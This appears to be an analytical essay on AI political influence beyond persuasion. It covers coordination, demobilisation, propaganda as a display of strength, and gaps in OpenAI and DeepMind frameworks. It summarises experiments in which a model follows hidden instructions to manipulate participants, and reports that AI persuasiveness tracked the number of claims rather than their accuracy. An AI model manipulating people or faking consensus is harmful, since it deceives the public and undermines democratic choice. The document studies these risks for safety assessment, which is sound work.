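# Threat models of AI influence that go beyond changing beliefs

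## How communication can change what people do without changing their opinions

Worries about artificial intelligence in politics mostly concern persuasion, where a chatbot or a flood of generated text changes what people think of a candidate or policy, and they vote accordingly. Propagandists, organizers and governments have long used other methods too, such as showing off their strength, helping sympathizers find each other, hiring fake supporters, and making it a nuisance to oppose them. *Influence* is any deliberate effect of communication on what people do, whether or not their opinions change. *Persuasion* is influence that works by changing a person's *issue beliefs*, meaning what that person thinks about a policy, candidate, group or fact. A *threat model* describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what result, and one that includes only persuasion will miss the other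 kinds of influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin et al., 2026) provides some evidence that AI's effects on behavior can differ from its effects on attitudes. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior.

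Suppose two towns each have 10,000 adults, of whom 3,000 think the regional government is corrupt and want it gone, equally strongly in both towns. On Saturday, all 3,000 protest in the river town's square, but only fifty people turn up in the hill town. A poll about the government would find no difference between the towns. But people in the river town have spent the week announcing in a busy online group that they will go, so everyone there expects a crowd. People in the hill town expect to stand in the square with fifty others and a line of police.

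Something close to this happened in Russia in December 2011, after fraud in the parliamentary elections. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied whether VKontakte (VK), the country's dominant social network, had increased protest across 625 cities, 133 of which had a demonstration on the first weekend. Cities with many VK users differ from cities with few in other ways too, so they used differences in VK use that came from how the network first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, and its first members were mostly fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, whose friends and relatives back home then joined early. Cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years had more VK users in 2011, while sending students a few years earlier or later made no such difference. They estimate that 10% more VK users made a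 protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%.

Higher VK use led to a *higher* pro-government vote, and weeks before the elections people in high-VK cities were less likely to tell a survey that they were ready to protest. These findings don't fit the obvious explanation that VK increased protest by spreading bad news about the government. VK's effect on protest was greater in larger cities. It was smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, though this shows clearly only in the larger cities. People split between the two networks can read about fraud on either one but have a harder time organizing. In a later chapter, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), the same economists report that activists had set up VK protest communities in almost every city with a protest, and that the results hold after correcting mistakes in two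 control variables. They acknowledge that peer pressure may also have contributed, and that a government with more warning might have censored or manipulated the network.

### The calculus of voting

Political scientists have a compact way to write down the decision to take part. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, proposed that a person votes if

pB − C + D > 0

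B is how much better things would be for the person if their preferred side won rather than lost. p is the person's estimate of the chance that their vote decides the result. C is the burden of taking part, mostly time and trouble, but in other settings also danger. D is whatever the person gets from taking part, win or lose, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty or standing up for their side.

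Suppose a win is worth $10,000 to a voter, the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in 100,000, and the trip to the polling station takes $5 worth of time. Then pB is ten cents, and without D the voter should stay home. Earlier theorists had reached roughly that conclusion, and Riker and Ordeshook found it bizarre that a rational-choice account of politics should call its most basic act irrational. A D worth $6 would get the voter to the polls, but so might a larger B. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that people vote to improve the well-being of others. If the voter also values the gain to each of 100,000 fellow citizens at only $10, pB rises to just over $10.

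Critics have long been suspicious of D, because if anyone who votes must have had a large enough D, no behavior could contradict the theory. Riker and Ordeshook accepted in a footnote that their broad notion of rationality was close to a tautology, but argued that theorists shouldn't rule some goals rational and others not. Ordeshook (2006) later pointed to a double standard: nobody complains of tautology when hunger explains a visit to a restaurant. But we can ask people whether they are hungry before they eat, so the comparison works only if D can also be detected without looking at who votes. The 1968 paper used four survey questions about citizen duty to do this, so the charge of tautology seems too strong.

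A more serious problem is that turnout changes even when people's sense of duty doesn't. Aytaç and Stokes (2019), in *Rethinking Political Participation*, point to Scotland, where 85% of eligible voters took part in the 2014 independence referendum, 20 percentage points above the Scottish average in the previous four British elections. They propose that staying home is itself psychologically uncomfortable, and more so the more a person thinks is at stake. If they are right, the stakes (B) and the sense of duty (D) are not independent, and a message about the stakes can get people to vote even when the chance of casting the deciding vote (p) is close to zero.

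### From the ballot to the street

In a protest, p and C both depend on the crowd. Writing n for the number of other people someone expects to turn up, the condition becomes

p(n)B − C(n) + D > 0

One person almost never decides whether a protest succeeds, so under the earlier definition p is as tiny as in an election. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2022), in *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, avoid this problem by changing the reward. In their model, rebelling has a cost c and brings a reward of 1 if the rebellion succeeds, so a rebel gets 1 − c if it succeeds and −c if it fails. Anyone who stays home gets 0. Because only participants enjoy the reward (pride at having been part of history, for example), p can stand for the chance that the movement wins, which grows with its size.

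On that reading, let B be 100 and D be 5, in arbitrary units, for a typical discontented resident of either town. In the river town, people expect 3,000 others, put the chance of success at 0.3, and think a crowd that size keeps them fairly safe, so C is 10. The sum is 30 − 10 + 5 = 25, and they go. In the hill town, people expect fifty others, put the chance of success at 0.01, and think arrest is very likely, so C is 30. The sum is 1 − 30 + 5 = −24, and they stay home. To get hill-town residents out by changing B alone, a campaigner would have to raise it from 100 to over 2,500, making them care more than twenty-five times as much. Convincing them that their neighbors are coming would also get them out, without changing B.

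Either expectation comes true if enough people hold it. This is a *coordination problem*, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. In the simplest version of Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr's model, where everyone knows how strong the regime is, a regime of middling strength allows two equilibria (outcomes in which no one would gain by changing only their own action): everyone rebels, or nobody does. Threshold models of protest also assume that each person's choice depends on what others do, with people joining once they see enough others join.

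Expecting a bigger crowd can make people less likely to join a protest. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong how many classmates they thought would join the annual July 1 democracy march. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates planned to go. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates and were then less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and were more likely to. The students reported their own attendance, though a separate check suggested that they answered honestly about sensitive political attitudes.

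One possible reason is free-riding. If the march needs a certain number and will get it anyway, one more person adds little, so p in its original sense falls as n rises. The students also thought a larger march more likely to provoke a crackdown, and joining a small one may be a stronger sign of a person's convictions. Cantoni and colleagues expect this pattern mainly in long-running movements under governments that respect some basic rights. In one-shot confrontations that end with the fall of a dictator or the crushing of a movement, they think expected numbers may well draw people in. They note that studies like the Russian one cannot separate the effect of learning that others will come from the effect of learning when and where to meet. The river town case is therefore possible and has decent evidence behind it, but whether expecting a larger crowd raises or lowers participation needs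 to be checked each time.

### Sorting the methods

The formula roughly distinguishes the methods of influence. Persuasion mainly changes B. Coordination changes p and C, and it is easier with *common knowledge*, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Without it, a resident who suspects that the neighbors agree still doesn't know whether they suspect it too. *Synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of wide agreement that someone creates with accounts or messages that are not independent, can also change p and C.

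Displays of strength raise the C that opponents expect. Some scholars count *hard propaganda*, heavy-handed official messages that few people find convincing, as such a display. A display is most informative when it is a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality it displays. Protesters send such signals too. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) shows in a formal model that the cost of turning out can make a protest more informative to a policymaker, because it makes those who come more credible.

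Appeals to group loyalty affect D and often produce *expressive acts*, things people say or share to show who they are or whose side they are on. Obstacles raise C directly. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr use the standard definition of state repression, any state action that raises the cost of collective action. In their model, a booming job market has the same effect as policing, because people give up more in wages when they spend a day protesting.

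*Mobilization* means getting people who already agree to act, and *demobilization* means keeping people from acting on views they still hold. Either can work by changing any term except, usually, B. The terms are not independent, though. Police violence raises C, but Aytaç and Stokes find that it can make protests grow because it also makes staying home harder to bear.

### Which beliefs change

Influence outside persuasion can still change beliefs. People in the river town believed that their neighbors were coming, while people in the hill town did not. This is a *belief about others*, a belief about what other people believe, want or will do. Beliefs about power are closely related, such as the belief that the police will shoot, or that the government is too weak to try.

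Influence can change someone's beliefs about an issue, change their beliefs about other people or about power, or sometimes change what they do without changing any relevant belief. In the first case, a resident learns that the governor took bribes and comes to want the government gone. In the second, someone who already wanted it gone learns that 3,000 people are going to the square, or sees armored cars parked around it. In the third, an organizer sends a reminder on the morning of the march, or the authorities cancel the buses. A stranded passenger now believes there is no bus, but their views of the government and of their neighbors haven't changed. Emotion can also work this way. When police in Turkey attacked demonstrators and the protests surged, Aytaç and Stokes found that the surge was explained by anger and moral outrage, not by falling support for the government or new confidence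 of success.

In practice, one message can change several beliefs at once. News that most of the town opposes the governor suggests that a protest would be large, and it also gives people some reason to think badly of the governor. *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs* (2011) models protest by citizens who must infer, from their personal information alone, both how good a successful revolution would be and what others are likely to do. Researchers who want to know which belief changed people's behavior therefore have to measure each one, preferably before anyone acts.

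Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational Choice and the Dynamics of Collective Political Action*, repeatedly interviewed a national panel in West Germany between 1987 and 1989. Discontent in 1987 predicted later protest, as did the beliefs that group action could succeed and that one's own participation mattered. Private rewards, including social pressure and the pleasure of self-expression, counted for less. That is some evidence against explaining participation by D, the private rewards, alone. It also suggests that people's perception of p, the chance that their own participation matters, can be far higher than a statistician's estimate, which leaves a communicator plenty of room to change it. Taking part in protest also changed many of these perceptions, so surveys that ask only about past protest are hard to interpret.

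### Hyska's case against irrationality

Another way to distinguish persuasion from propaganda could be that persuasion gives people reasons, while propaganda bypasses them. In *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, the philosopher Megan Hyska (2022) calls the second claim irrationalism, the view that propaganda is defined by its connection to irrationality in the audience. One definition she cites describes propaganda as "an argument that bypasses reason", while other versions locate the irrationality in conduct. Hyska grants that propaganda often exploits irrationality but denies that it has to, and offers two classes of counterexample.

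One class is hard propaganda. The Syrian state under Hafiz al-Assad praised him as the country's "premier pharmacist", which, according to the ethnographer Lisa Wedeen, nobody believed. But Syrians could see that the state was able to fill the media with absurdities. The other class is propaganda by the deed. Nineteenth-century anarchists wanted to demonstrate the power of the working class and the fallibility of the state through acts such as protest, sabotage or assassination. This appealed to them partly because workers came home too tired to read pamphlets. The anarchist Paul Brousse gave the example of an 1877 protest in Bern, where police attacked marchers for displaying a red flag. Swiss workers who had thought they were free could see that they were not.

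Both classes work by demonstrating something instead of asserting it. A woman who says she speaks fluent Urdu can prove it by speaking it, so nobody has to take her word. Likewise, people who watch a state dominate the media have real evidence that the state is powerful, so changing their minds is clearly rational. Keeping quiet afterwards isn't irrational either, if they want to survive.

Hyska herself raises a difficulty with the Syrian case. The regime made people recite the praise, and someone who does that may lose any coherent story about what he stands for, which looks like a kind of irrationality. She replies that not all hard propaganda requires recitation. That seems right, but it means the counterexample depends on the milder cases.

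An irrationalist could also refuse to call any of this propaganda and keep the word for messages that bypass reason. Hyska replies that this concept would not be specifically political, since people can be irrational about anything. She points to accounts in which propaganda acts on groups, such as Hannah Arendt's view that totalitarian propaganda aims at "organization of the polity".

That dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, and a threat model doesn't need to settle it. The point about evidence matters more. Hyska counts false information as information, and a staged crowd can lead a careful reasoner to a false conclusion about who is strong. Lessons in spotting bad arguments would not help that person much, because the mistake came from the fake crowd and not from their reasoning.

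## What current assessments of AI persuasion measure

AI companies consider more than changed opinions. Their published policies mention behavior, influence operations and election interference, and one of them explicitly bans demobilization. Their tests are narrower. In the main experiments, one person talks with one model, and researchers then measure whether that person's opinion has changed and sometimes whether they will sign or donate something.

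### What the companies have promised

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tests for before releasing a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Net new means that nobody could bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criteria they fail.

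The definition of severe harm would probably exclude them by itself. A party could steal an election without killing anyone, and the harm would be hard to measure in money. The other criteria exclude less than they seem to. Troll farms existed before chatbots, but if AI lets five people do the work of five hundred, the drop in cost could make the result net new. Demobilization, which keeps the other side's voters at home on election day, might meet the last criterion more easily than a gradual shift in opinion would, because its harm is immediate and hard to undo.

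OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways of handling persuasion: the company's published rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 29 of that year, forbid customers to use its services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The policies don't define demobilization. They also ban intimidation, spam, impersonation and interfering with people's human rights, so the forbidden uses go well beyond persuasion. But these bans work only if OpenAI catches the customers who break them, and they don't measure how good a model is at demobilizing people.

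OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European rules, brings back harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. The others are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which includes influence operations and election interference, so it doesn't strictly require a change of opinion. For each of the other three categories, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and describes three tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand.

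That seems right for a network of fake accounts. The harm depends on how many accounts there are and whether people believe they are independent, and a test conversation with the model doesn't show either. But OpenAI can directly monitor only its own services, and without tiers it's unclear what finding would delay a release.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. These definitions can therefore cover some harms that don't depend on anyone's opinions. Article 5 of the Act is still fairly narrow, since it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

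Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind has set a threshold for harmful manipulation. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for this risk, a point past which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. DeepMind calls the level exploratory. The April 2026 version of the framework added lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation.

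The wording excludes a lot of influence. Read literally, it requires a model to change both beliefs and behavior. Suppose a hill-town resident already wants the government gone, and a chatbot only reminds him to march. That wouldn't count, though it might if the chatbot also convinced him that his neighbors were coming, since that is a belief too. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also describes the level as concerning "direct human-AI interactions". That would leave out people who decide to join after seeing an AI-generated video of a packed square that someone else posted, because they have never interacted with the model.

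DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of a model at this level, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for changes of opinion, but less so for a false announcement, on the morning of a march, that the organizers have called it off.

The broadest review from outside the companies is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that AI-generated content measurably changes people's beliefs in experiments and that models with more computing power behind them change more minds, but it found little evidence so far that AI content is manipulating people at scale. The lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for such manipulation, and opinion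 surveys alone would miss demobilization.

### DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind ran the most thorough test of the manipulation that DeepMind worries about, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They use the word persuasion for any influence on belief or behavior, and manipulation for the part of it that gets around a person's ability to reason. They treat coercion and nudging as separate topics, so their subject excludes armored cars on the square, cancelled buses, and a true report that 3,000 people are coming. It might include a faked crowd, because they count misrepresentation as a way of getting around someone's reasoning.

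Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, the question was about a public policy, how to split money between a safe and a risky investment fund, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third of them then read flip cards that favored one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. With half of these people, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and with the other half, it was told not to deceive or invent misinformation.

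Afterwards, participants rated their view again and then made two choices they believed were real. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake bonus money on their chosen investments. In the health studies, they could ask to see an adviser and trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

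On policy, the AI did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them, and getting signatures, but not at getting donations. On finance, it did better at changing views and getting people to stake money, but not at sending them to an adviser. On health, it had no clear effect on behavior, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. These comparisons are with one-sided cards rather than no message, so they show what a conversation adds to a short piece of advocacy.

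Telling the model to be manipulative changed its messages much more than its effect on people. In the policy studies, 30.3% of messages used at least one manipulative tactic with those instructions and 8.8% did without them, but people were about equally likely to change their minds or sign. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior. A regulator who counted manipulative phrases would therefore learn fairly little about how much influence a model has.

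The petitions and donations let these studies measure more than attitudes, but they don't isolate mobilization, because participants saw only a petition that matched their final view. Suppose 40 out of 100 people end up on the model's side after reading the cards, and 60 out of 100 after talking to the AI, and that half of the supporters in each group sign. The AI produces 30 signatures and the cards produce 20, even though the AI's supporters are no more willing to act. To find out whether AI can move people who already agree to act, researchers would have to look only at those who agreed at the start, or measure attitudes and actions in a way that can show whether they diverge. Tappin and colleagues found that they did diverge in their petition experiments.

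DeepMind's results also weakly suggest that a change in belief is a poor stand-in for a change in behavior. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or US to take the actions they were offered, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. The policies differed between countries, so the comparison reveals little about why.

The researchers also came close to measuring beliefs about others. They counted how often the model tried eight manipulative tactics, including pressure to conform and disparaging outsiders, but they didn't ask participants what they thought other people believed or would do. They acknowledge that studying conversations with individuals only partly addresses the manipulation of groups, and that they did not study the use of AI to produce material for influence campaigns.

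### How much AI changes opinions

The evidence on opinions themselves is now strong. Akbulut and colleagues summarize *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and others, *Science*, 2025) as finding that a model's persuasiveness depended mostly on how much factual material it put into the conversation, not on its size or how well it tailored its messages to the person.

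Much of the same team then compared AI with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each on average, and earned bonuses for changing minds. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with either a debater or an AI. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

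The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight more hours studying the AI that beat them. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

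Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting change of 1.9 points from one conversation is still impressive. But anyone hoping to change a country's opinions this way would have to keep talking to people or time the conversations shortly before a vote.

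Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was better than canvassers at raising money for charity, though neither had a detectable effect on a new donation months later. The other outcomes they measured were attitudes. They did not ask whether people who came to support a policy would campaign for it, or whether those who still opposed it had become less inclined to fight it.

### What the skeptics said, and what has changed

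Before these experiments, several researchers thought that fears about AI and disinformation were exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier examined three reasons for alarm and doubted them all: that generative AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation. They argued that there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that demand limited its spread. Making it look better would change little, because cruder material already satisfied the people who wanted it. The evidence that tailored messages persuade much better was also thin. The philosopher Dan Williams has similarly argued that political persuasion is very difficult, and that people tend to seek out material that fits their existing views.

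The general claim that a stranger can't change people's political views much in a short conversation now looks wrong, at least for views reported right afterwards. The claim about personalization has held up better. The 2025 experiments found that personalization had only small effects, although Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive.

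The new experiments don't resolve the argument about demand. Participants received money for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also note that how many people see a piece of content varies far more than how persuasive it is. If an AI conversation moves people by 10 points but only one adult in a thousand will complete it, average opinion moves by 0.01 points. A television advertisement that moves people by only 0.1 points but reaches half of adults moves average opinion five times as much.

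This is a serious obstacle for a propagandist who has to find an audience, but less of one for a company whose chatbot people already consult. Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to bias its chatbot's answers would therefore already have an audience.

The skeptics' arguments are also mostly about persuasion. If opinions are hard to change, a government or party has reason to put more effort into methods that don't depend on changing them. Some of these methods also need an audience, since a fake petition is useless if nobody hears of it. But the audience can be much smaller, such as a few dozen legislators who want to know what their constituents think.

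### Two predictions about a persuaded society

Laboratory experiments on AI persuasion last minutes, while the larger fears concern influence over years. One fear, which people working on AI safety were discussing by 2021, is that people will come to trust an AI as they trust a spouse or close friend. Such relationships can change someone's outlook, but they take personal time, so no human can have them with a million people, as an AI companion or assistant could. The AI could change people's views over many conversations, as long as they kept returning to it before the effect of the last one wore off. Groups that put the most effort into spreading their beliefs would then keep more of their members and pass on their ideas more faithfully. The result could be sealed-off communities that can't cooperate, or a very stable dictatorship.

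There are good reasons to doubt that AI persuasion will have large effects. Our ancestors often manipulated each other, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to fool people who are on their guard. Political canvassing has also tended to have small effects. The decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found partly fits this, since one conversation with a stranger has little effect after ten months. But the fear is about repeated conversations with something familiar, and they list these as a subject for future research.

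Nearly every step of this story requires people to adopt new beliefs. There are a few exceptions, such as a government filling the internet with fake users to make its views look like the majority's, or studying people's conversations to predict who is likely to join a protest. Neither requires a persuasive chatbot, so either could happen sooner than the other steps.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how an elite would use cheap persuasion. A society chooses between policy 0 and policy 1 by majority, and p is the share of people who support policy 1. Circumstances determine which policy the elite wants in each period, and getting that policy is worth H to the elite. Moving support from p to p′ costs c(p′ − p), and each further step costs more than the last.

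In the final period, the elite pays to bring opinion to one half if that costs less than H, and otherwise leaves it alone. At one half, the model lets the elite choose the policy. The elite never moves opinion by more than Δ, where c(Δ) = H. Suppose H = 4 and c(x) = 100x², so that Δ = 0.2. An elite that wants policy 1 and has 40% support pays 1 to reach one half. With 25% support, that would cost 6.25, which is more than H, so the elite doesn't try. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the elite with 25% support pays about 1.56 to reach one half.

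In earlier periods, the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next. An evenly divided public is convenient because it takes little effort to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split:

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

Cheaper persuasion moves opinion toward an even split faster. When two rival elites take turns in power, an even split also helps the rival, so each elite also has a reason to push opinion further than the other can afford to bring it back. With the numbers above, that means past 70% in the final period. Better persuasion technology can therefore make a society either more or less polarized.

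All of this depends on p being a share of opinions. Kunievsky mentions incentives that mobilize turnout as one way elites influence support, but turnout doesn't fit the model well. Suppose 40% of the public support a policy and 60% oppose it. An elite could create an even split by persuading a sixth of the opponents to switch sides. Or it could get a third of the opponents to stay at home, so that 40 supporters face 40 opponents at the polls without anyone's opinion having changed. An elite that finds demobilization easier than persuasion has no need to divide the public, and the prediction of growing polarization no longer follows.

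The table compares the main documents and studies by mechanism. "Covers" means the work names the mechanism or measures its effect, "partly" means it would catch some cases, and "omits" means it would catch few or none.

| | Issue beliefs | Displays of strength | Mobilization | Synthetic consensus | Group loyalty | Demobilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
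| OpenAI's usage policies | Covers | Partly (intimidation) | Partly (campaigning) | Partly (spam, impersonation) | Omits | Covers |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Covers | Omits | Partly (distorted behavior) | Partly (influence operations) | Omits | Partly (election interference) |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Covers | Omits | Partly (in conversation) | Partly (in conversation) | Omits | Partly (in conversation) |
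| Akbulut and colleagues | Covers | Omits | Partly (petitions, donations) | Partly (pressure to conform) | Partly (disparaging outsiders) | Omits |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Covers | Omits | Partly (donations) | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Kunievsky | Covers | Omits | Partly (turnout, in passing) | Omits | Omits | Omits |

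## Propaganda as a display of strength

Trajan's Column in Rome depicts the emperor's conquest of Dacia in 184 carved scenes spiraling up a thirty-meter shaft. From the ground, people can make out only the lowest two turns. The historian Paul Veyne argued that the column's excess impressed people with Trajan's power, whether or not they followed the story. He thought loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian country work the same way, and that their presence everywhere matters more than what they broadcast.

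Many scholars explain hard propaganda as a display of the government's strength. Chinese viewers often make fun of *Xinwen Lianbo*, the country's main television news program, which airs at seven every evening. But in these scholars' account, viewers also see that nobody can take it off the air, so they expect a protest to be more dangerous and less likely to succeed.

The best-known case is the Syrian cult of Hafiz al-Assad, which Hyska used as a counterexample. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), Wedeen argued that Syrians only had to act as if they revered Assad, and that everyone who did so in public showed everyone else what the state could make people say. Fieldwork like Wedeen's can show that people saw through the cult and took part anyway, but it is less able to show that the cult kept them obedient. Syria also had prisons and secret police, and people who already feared the state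 may have gone along with the cult without it making them more afraid.

### When a campaign reveals strength

*Propaganda as Signaling* (Haifeng Huang, 2015) formally models the idea. In the model, citizens don't know whether their government is strong enough to crush a protest, so they judge its strength by how much propaganda it puts out. A simplified numerical version shows when this inference makes sense.

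Suppose a quiet population is worth 4 to any government. A propaganda campaign costs a strong government 2 and a weak one 5, because a weak government has to buy off editors, plead with local officials and put up with jokes it can't punish. Citizens stay home if they see a campaign and protest if they don't. A strong government gets 4 − 2 = 2 by campaigning and 0 by keeping silent, so it campaigns. A weak one would get 4 − 5 = −1, so it keeps silent. The citizens' rule therefore turns out to be correct. Only strong governments campaign, and a campaign proves strength regardless of what it says. This works whenever

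cost to a strong government < value of quiet < cost to a weak government

Now suppose AI cuts the two costs to 0.5 and 1. A weak government that campaigns can get 4 − 1 = 3, so it will want to campaign too. Let q be the probability that citizens gave to the government being strong before they saw anything. If both types always campaign, Bayes' rule gives

P(strong | campaign) = q × 1 / (q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1) = q

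The citizens have learned nothing, but they may still not protest. Suppose they stay home if they think the government is at least 50% likely to be strong. With q = 0.6, they stay home under either government. The weak government, which got 0 when its lack of propaganda revealed its weakness, now gets 3, and the strong one gets 3.5 instead of 2. Both governments can therefore benefit from the loss of the signal, and the weak one gains more.

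With q = 0.3, if every government campaigned, the campaigns would scare nobody, so no government would pay for one. In one equilibrium, weak governments campaign three-sevenths of the time, and citizens who see a campaign stay home only a quarter of the time. Seeing a campaign still raises citizens' estimate that the government is strong from 0.3 to 0.5, but this is a much smaller increase than when weak governments couldn't afford to campaign.

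A strong government could also respond by campaigning more. If costs rise in proportion to size, a campaign five times as large costs the strong government 2.5 and a weak one 5, and again only the strong one would run it. Lower costs alone therefore don't stop a campaign from signaling strength. The signal fails if both governments' costs become nearly equal, or if people can't tell the huge campaign from the ordinary one. The second problem seems likely online, where each person sees only their own feed.

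The model also assumes that stronger governments produce more propaganda. In a different kind of model, where the government and its opponents can both pay to communicate, propaganda appears only when the government is moderately strong, because neither side gains by spending on a nearly certain outcome. Citizens who see very little propaganda might then have a government too strong to need it.

### Evidence from China and Vietnam

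Huang's 2015 evidence came from students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8.0% said they had studied for them even somewhat actively. The rest half-listened, crammed for the exam or skipped classes. Students who remembered more of the pro-government content were no more satisfied with the government than students who remembered less, but they were less willing to take part in dissent.

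Able students may both remember more and judge the government's strength more accurately. Huang partly addressed this by comparing students of similar academic standing, family income and party membership. But what students remembered was not randomly assigned. Caution, for example, might lead a student both to pay attention in political classes and to avoid protests.

*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang 2018) avoids that problem by using an experiment. In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group read a gushing poem by an editor at the state news agency about President Xi Jinping's tour of state media, with a photograph of a slogan in which the state broadcaster declared its absolute loyalty to the Party. The second read an editorial that used language recalling the Cultural Revolution to attack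 Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticized Xi's demand for media loyalty. The third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with the state's New Year television gala, which people in China had widely mocked. The control group read nothing.

Everyone then gave their views on the country's situation, the government's responsiveness, its anticorruption campaign and its propaganda, and said whether they would like to move abroad. Huang added these five answers together to make an index. Finally, participants said whether they would join a "collective walk", a common code word for a protest.

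| Message | Change in opinion of the regime (index with a range of 5) | Change in willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.313 | −0.067 |
| Attack on Ren | −0.203 | −0.084 |
| Report on the gala | −0.053 | −0.059 |
| All three pooled | −0.188 | −0.069 |

People who read propaganda thought worse of the regime and were also less willing to protest against it. The gala report's effect on opinion could easily be due to chance, and the effects of the report and the poem on willingness to protest are each statistically weak. The pooled effect on protest is more certain, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.014 to −0.124, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. No subgroup that Huang checked became more favorable to the regime, not even people who had said beforehand that China needs a strong government.

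These are stated intentions, reported minutes after reading a short text. The participants were younger and better educated than most Chinese people, though Huang points out that such people are also more politically active. Many had probably seen the messages before, so the measured effects may be smaller than those of a new message.

Propaganda made participants criticize the government more, so it is unlikely that it made them more guarded about the survey rather than more afraid of the state. I think the bigger limitation is that Huang didn't measure how strong people thought the government was.

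 The step from reading propaganda to fearing the state is therefore an inference.

In *A Warning from Above*, Trinh and Truong (2025) surveyed 950 people in Vietnam in an experiment on propaganda against protesters. Such propaganda could reduce support for protests by making the protesters look bad, or by showing that the government is willing and able to punish them. The results suggest that the threat of punishment may matter more.

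### What people think others believe

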